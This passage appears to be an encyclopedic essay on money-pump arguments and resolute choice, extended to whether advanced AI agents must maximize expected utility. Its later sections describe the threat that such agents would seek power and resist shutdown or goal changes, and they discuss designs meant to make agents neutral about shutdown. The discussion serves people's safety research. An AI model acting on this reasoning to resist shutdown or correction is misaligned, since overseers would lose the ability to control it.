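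Verbeek criticizes the pragmatic standard that McClennen used to defend resoluteness. He compares planning with forming beliefs. Careful reasoning sometimes leads to a false belief, and a careless guess may be true without being rational. Verbeek thinks success is likewise neither necessary nor sufficient to make a way of planning rational. At most, the agent needs a justified belief that its method will not fail in the circumstances.

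He adds that an agent with cyclic preferences has no best outcome by which to measure success. A resolute agent that keeps A would still prefer C, so it cannot claim to have got what it most wanted. This weakens the argument from Verbeek's own tree, in which the resolute agent seemed to do best because it reached A. It matters less in the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent only has to show that A is better than A−, which nobody disputes.

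Verbeek concludes that the right way to plan depends on the case. The agent that minimizes regret should be resolute. A person who may become addicted to a drug should be sophisticated and avoid the drug, because they will probably lack the willpower to stop. A boy who finds girls repellent but expects to change his mind should let his preferences change and follow them, rather than go to a boys' boarding school to prevent the change.

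### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) devised a case that tests how far one is willing to take resoluteness. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire pays tomorrow morning, and the person keeps the money whether or not they drink. They may not use hypnosis or arrange a penalty for backing out.

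By the afternoon, drinking would bring the agent only a day's illness. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will not drink, so it cannot form the intention and gets no money. A resolute agent forms the intention, collects the million and drinks. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier accept this result and hold that rationality requires the agent to drink, given that it did well to adopt the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers do not generally share this view, and those who find it absurd count it against resolute choice.

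In the fee tree, keeping B gives the agent the gamble it wanted at the start, whereas drinking the toxin achieves nothing, since the agent has already profited from intending to drink it. Someone could therefore approve of keeping B and still refuse to drink. McClennen cannot easily make this distinction, because he judges a whole way of deliberating by how well the agent does by using it.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) sets out two tests Gauthier proposed for when to keep a plan. In 1994 he suggested that an agent should keep an assurance it has given unless doing so would leave it worse off than if it had never given one. The same test can apply to plans. By this test, the resolute agent should keep its plan in the Upfront Money Pump, since without one it would have ended up with A−. Someone facing the toxin should also keep their plan, because a million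 dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. In Raiffa's version of the urn, where there is no fee, the agent may drop its plan, because without one it would have taken the sure million, which it prefers once it holds a white ball.

In 1997 Gauthier offered a narrower test for temptation. Someone plans to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break, but afterwards wants to watch another. Even then, they would prefer to watch only one tomorrow. Gauthier calls this a "vanishing point" preference and thinks they should follow it instead of their momentary preference. The 2017 paper objects that the tempted viewer would be happier still with a rule that allowed this one exception. Only someone who already wants to treat similar occasions alike has a reason to reject such a rule.

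Bratman, whose work on the subject includes *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), appeals to how the agent will feel afterwards. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his no-regret condition requires that the agent would be glad at the end if it kept to its plan and would regret it if it did not. The television viewer meets both requirements. The condition does not support drinking the toxin, because someone who has drunk it has no reason to be glad, and someone who has the million and did not drink has nothing to regret.

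It also gives little support to keeping A in the Upfront Money Pump. Dropping the plan there leads only to C, and if the agent's preferences are stable, it will still prefer C to A at the end and will not be glad that it refused C. With other cyclic preferences, an agent can regret dropping its plan. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go one higher, yet he would rather be at 0 than in agony at 1,000. If he plans to stop but goes on whenever he prefers to, he will end up in agony and regret it.

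In later work, Bratman has moved away from the idea that a rational agent keeps its plan against its present preferences. He suggests that the agent may instead be under rational pressure to change those preferences. This avoids the first half of Gustafsson's dilemma, but Bratman must still answer the second.

### A money pump for ambiguity aversion

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, extend the argument to agents who, like Jaffray's, dislike betting at unknown odds. Suppose an agent would rather bet that a fair coin lands heads than that extraterrestrial life exists, and would also rather bet against heads than against extraterrestrial life, where each bet pays the same prize. Elga and Gustafsson show that the agent will lose at least one of these preferences after learning a piece of news, whatever the news is.

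The news is whether the two claims, heads and extraterrestrial life, are both true or both false, or whether only one is true. If they match, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet on extraterrestrial life does, so the agent is indifferent between them. It is likewise indifferent between the two bets against. If they do not match, there are two possibilities:

- The agent now prefers the bet on extraterrestrial life to the bet on heads. Its original preference for betting on heads has then disappeared on one answer and reversed on the other.
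- The agent likes the bet on heads at least as much. Because the claims do not match, a bet on heads now pays exactly when a bet against extraterrestrial life does, and a bet on extraterrestrial life pays exactly when a bet against heads does. The agent therefore likes betting against extraterrestrial life at least as much as betting against heads, and its original preference for the latter has gone.

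The agent originally preferred bet X to bet Y. X− is X with a small penalty added. The penalty makes the agent strictly prefer Y after either answer, though it still prefers X− to Y beforehand. If the agent starts with X−, it can either pay a further small penalty to keep X− and end the trading, or hear the news and then choose between X− and Y. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would choose Y whatever it heard, so it pays, although it could have kept X− for free.

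Naive and myopic agents do not pay in that tree, so Elga and Gustafsson use a different one for them. The agents start with a slightly improved version of Y and can swap it for X−, which they prefer. After hearing the news, they swap X− for plain Y and end up with a worse version of what they started with.

The proof makes few assumptions about how the agent handles ambiguity, and like the Upfront Money Pump it does not require the agent to trust its own rationality after a mistake. But it assumes that, after hearing the news, the agent will choose whichever of X− and Y it then prefers. A resolute agent would decline to pay, hear the news and keep X− as planned. Elga and Gustafsson mention such agents only in a footnote, which refers readers to Gustafsson's book and an earlier paper by Rabinowicz. The proof gives anyone who accepts separability a strong new argument against ambiguity aversion.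 But defenders of resolute choice reject separability, and the proof gives them no new reason to accept it.

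## Do money pumps force advanced AI agents to maximize expected utility?

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI have used money pumps to predict how it will behave. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of their argument in 2007, and many others have restated it since. It is known as the coherence argument:

- If an agent does not maximize expected utility, it is liable to choose strategies that leave it worse off, by its own preferences, than some other strategy open to it.
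- Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not choose such strategies.
- Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI agents will maximize expected utility.

The conclusion matters because an expected-utility maximizer could be dangerous. With most goals, it would have reason to gather money and power, and to stop people from shutting it down or changing those goals. Those who make this argument usually expect only that an advanced agent will come close enough to perfect coherence that nobody could rely on its inconsistencies to shut it down.

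### What the theorems prove

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem establishes the first premise. People who make the argument often cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy the four axioms. Their theorem implies that an agent that violates an axiom is not an expected-utility maximizer, but it does not imply that the agent will lose anything. The same is true of Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

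Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they don't restrict what the agent wants. The complete class theorem comes closer to showing that agents must maximize expected utility. It shows that a rule for acting on observations is not worse than any other rule exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

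Thornley's critics replied that every theorem has assumptions and that a plain-English summary need not list them all. One critic offered a short proof about an agent that puts a price on every switch between two states of the world. If no round trip of switches costs this agent money overall, its preferences cannot be cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. The critic acknowledged that an agent that can price every switch already has complete preferences.

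Money pumps could still support the premise, but they depend on assumptions that someone may reject. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences can resist them. The Upfront Money Pump does not need that assumption, so an agent with cyclic preferences is still vulnerable to it even if its other preferences are incomplete.

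### A money pump for Completeness

Completeness can fail because an agent has a preferential gap between two options, a lack of preference that persists when one option becomes slightly better or worse. This is easy to mistake for indifference, but an agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once someone adds a dollar to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, even if the egg comes with an extra dollar.

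Suppose an agent has A, prefers it to A−, a slightly worse version of A, and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. At node 1 it can keep A or give it up for a choice at node 2 between B and A−. It does not prefer A to B, so it may give up A. It does not prefer B to A−, so it may then take A−, although it could have kept A. Broome's Abraham loses this way when he turns back at the mountain. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson concedes that a trader could not rely on this pump, because the agent may take B and lose nothing.

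Thornley proposes that such agents follow a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one they have already turned down. At node 2 the agent has turned down A, so it rules out A− and takes B. It doesn't prefer A− to B, so the policy doesn't require it to act against its preferences.

Thornley also proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which offers it will receive, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X and later chooses between Y and Z. The policy would force it to act against a preference only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left the agent with Z, which it likes less than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. An agent that foresaw that both later options were worse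 than X would have kept X.

The proof fails for cyclic preferences because an agent may prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. A resolute agent may then have to act against a strict preference, as it does when it refuses C in the Upfront Money Pump. Keeping B in the fee tree raises a similar problem. An agent with preferential gaps only has to use an earlier choice to break a tie.

Gustafsson replied that Thornley's policy is the "Conservative Approach" to resolute choice, which he had already rejected in his book. He again objected that the agent has no reason at node 2 to rule out A−, since A is no longer available. He added that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, because an agent could also avoid them by having complete preferences. This point also counts against the coherence argument, because if either the policy or complete preferences would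 prevent the loss, the wish to avoid losses gives an agent no particular reason to have complete preferences.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson's book also contains a stronger pump meant to force the agent to pay. It relies on a rule of precaution, under which the agent does not make a move that could leave it with something worse than the alternative and could not leave it with anything better. In the two-node pump, an agent following this rule keeps A at node 1 and loses nothing. Gustafsson therefore adds more offers. Let A−− be slightly worse than A−, and B− slightly worse than B. The agent has a preferential gap between every version of A and every version of B. It starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading.

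- Node 1: swap A for A−, or refuse.
- Node 2: swap A for A−−, or refuse.
- Node 3: swap A for B, or refuse.
- Node 4: swap A for B−, or refuse and keep A.

At node 4 the agent may choose either option. Refusing at node 3 could therefore leave it with B−, which is worse than B, but not with anything it prefers to B, so it would accept B. At node 2 it is in effect choosing between A−− and B, and may choose either. Refusing at node 1 could therefore leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, but not with anything it prefers to A−. So it accepts A− at node 1, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

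The agent gives up A to guard against choices that it is free not to make. It could refuse every offer without acting against any of its preferences. Under Thornley's policy, an agent that has refused B at node 3 will not take B− at node 4, and one that has refused A− at node 1 will not take A−− at node 2. Refusing at node 1 can then lead only to A or B. A is better than A−, and B is not worse, so the rule of precaution now requires the agent to refuse.

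Gustafsson anticipates part of this reply. He grants that an agent may seem to need no precaution if it is certain how it will break later ties, and that his argument would fail if breaking a tie the other way were irrational. He appeals to separability to show that it isn't irrational, so even the stronger pump depends on the principle McClennen rejected.

Thornley also distinguishes what rationality requires from what AI agents will do. Gustafsson argues that rational agents have complete preferences, whereas the coherence argument predicts that advanced AI agents will have them. Even if nobody can justify the policy at node 2, an AI agent could follow it and avoid losses without giving up anything it prefers. Gustafsson sees no reason for artificial agents to be less likely than others to consider only the options still open to them. But the coherence argument has to show that they will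 reason this way, and the money pump assumes it.

### Would an agent complete its own preferences?

An agent that can avoid losses with incomplete preferences might still gain by completing them. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that it would, using an example in which John and David share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John likes anchovy less than either, and David likes it more than either. They receive random offers to swap their pizza for another and accept only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

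They can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees that he will sometimes let a mushroom pizza become anchovy, and David agrees that he will sometimes let an anchovy pizza become pepperoni. If they set the probabilities correctly, both gain, because they will end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with preferences like the pair's has a reason to complete them, by contract or by modifying itself.

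In this example, John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Thornley replied that an agent that looked ahead while trading would not need the contract. It could swap mushroom for anchovy, take pepperoni if someone offered it, and refuse to go back to mushroom. Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which offers will come, so the agent may have to decide about anchovy without knowing whether it can later get pepperoni.

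Thornley's response was to treat an uncertain series of offers as a gamble. Suppose an agent judges careers by love and money but has no exact rate for trading one against the other. Accountancy scores 0 for love and 10 for money, while music scores 10 for love and 0 for money. The agent prefers one career to another only if it scores higher both when love is weighted 0.4 and money 0.6, and when the weights are reversed. If the agent gives up accountancy for music, it has an even chance of later being offered accountancy at slightly higher pay, scoring 11 for money, which it would accept. The switch therefore averages 5 for love and 5.5 for money.

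| Weight on love | Stay in accountancy | Switch to music |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Staying is better with one weighting and switching with the other, so the agent has no preference and loses nothing by its own standards if it stays. A critic of Thornley thought the agent should switch, because it would get either better-paid accountancy or music, and it considers neither worse than its present job. Thornley answered that judging gambles this way, one event at a time, would itself produce cyclic preferences.

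Incomplete preferences do cause difficulties under risk. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, given enough different outcomes, they make Independence incompatible with another plausible axiom, Negative Dominance, which states that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. In the career example, suppose a job scores 5.5 for both love and money, and a coin toss offers either 12 for love and 0 for money or the reverse. The toss averages 6 for each, so the agent prefers it to the job, but the agent prefers neither possible result to the job. An agent that gives up Completeness may therefore have to give up Independence or Negative Dominance as well.

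*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) formalizes the idea that earlier options can break ties. At each node, the agent finds the plans that its preferences allow and rules out any that were worse than another of these plans earlier in the tree. Petersen proves that such an agent never takes an avoidable loss if its preferences contain no cycles. The result holds for sophisticated agents, and for naive ones if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. These agents therefore do not need resolute choice in McClennen's full sense, but their rule still violates separability because it takes account of options that are no longer open.

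Following such a rule might gradually make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete, since each option it turns down limits what it may choose later. Petersen argues that this will not happen when the agent can foresee its options. Once a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But the mule could just as well have set off towards the water. For agents that meet options they had not known about, Petersen proves that some gaps in their preferences always remain. One critic objected that the agent still completes its preferences, but does so all at once when it picks a plan.

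Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to solve the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a useful agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its off switch. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley showed that agents that satisfy certain conditions, including transitive preferences and backward induction, act on their preferences between being shut down and continuing. Many would try to prevent shutdown because they could achieve more by continuing to run. An agent with a preferential gap between the two would not give anything up to make either more likely, even if one became slightly better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats incomplete preferences as necessary for safety. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, though, the agent would have a reason to close the gap.

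### What would make an AI agent resolute?

Training gives some reason to expect AI agents to keep their plans. In reinforcement learning, developers often score a whole sequence of actions and adjust the system to make high-scoring sequences more likely. A system that starts on a good plan and then drops it gets a lower score for the sequence. This training therefore favours whatever works best over the whole decision tree, even if an agent comparing its options afresh at a later node would choose something else.

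But the same training may push an agent towards expected utility theory without any money pump. The score is usually a single number, so it ranks every pair of outcomes. Developers also usually train for the highest average score, which rewards a system for maximizing expected utility with the score as its utility function. A trained agent's own preferences may not match its score, however. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that training could complete an agent's preferences in advance, as the contract does for John and David. Thornley replies that developers who can shape an agent's preferences could also choose to leave them incomplete.

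An agent also has to be able to keep a plan. It needs a record of its plan and the options it turned down, and it must be able to predict that it will act on that record.

The pressure to avoid money pumps also depends on whether anyone can run one. To exploit an AI agent, a trader must know its preferences and control the order of its offers, and few people could do this to a system much more capable than themselves. Other AI agents might manage it, and an agent with cyclic preferences could waste resources even without a trader. But to become immune to pumps, the agent would have to give up some of its current rankings, and if it rarely meets a pump, it may do better to keep them and accept the occasional loss. Predictions about AI agents therefore depend on how often pumps occur, although Gustafsson's argument about rationality does not.

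AI researchers often discuss resolute choice under the name "updatelessness", as Petersen notes, but updateless decision theory requires more than keeping a plan. The theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, requires an agent to follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even if it never adopted that policy. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on tails. The agent first hears about this when the coin has landed tails and the predictor asks for $100. A resolute agent may refuse, because it has made no plan to pay. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average. McClennen came close to this view in his note about agents that never made a resolution. But updateless agents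 usually maximize expected utility as judged from the start, which McClennen's agent need not do.

### The preferences of language models

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent the preferences of language models are. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that current models' preferences are highly coherent, and more so in larger models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurement with seven models. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, and fitted a utility function to its answers. The fitted functions correctly predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing.

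The researchers then tested whether these preferences affect what the models do. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. When the researchers just urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. So the models could improve their work, but the outcomes they ranked highly did not lead them to do so. A money pump requires preferences that guide an agent's actions, and coherent answers do not show that a model has them.

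Other results cast doubt on this coherence. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Random variation around a single ranking could not explain the cycles they found, even after they allowed for question wording and option order. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, although one ranking was enough for some models on some tasks.

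These findings can be reconciled with the 94% figure, since a single ranking can predict most choices even if the remaining errors follow a pattern. But if a model's choices come from several rankings, it could adopt a plan under one and drop it under another. It would then resemble Rabinowicz's husband and wife more than a single agent with cyclic preferences.

The models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had few cycles in their preferences, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different axiom from Independence and requires that a choice between two options not depend on what else is available. The worst violations came from models that favoured options because of their position in the list, so they may reveal little about what those models value. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments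 Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the estimates, but the models were judging someone else's preferences.

Forced choices are also a poor test of Completeness. A model with a preferential gap may choose at random, just as an indifferent model would. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to make one option slightly better and see whether the model now reliably chooses it.

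None of these experiments tests whether a model keeps a plan, and no published experiment seems to. As with people, such a test would have to establish which option the model prefers when offered the choice on its own. The experimenter could then let the model adopt a plan that requires choosing the other option, and offer it the same choice partway through.
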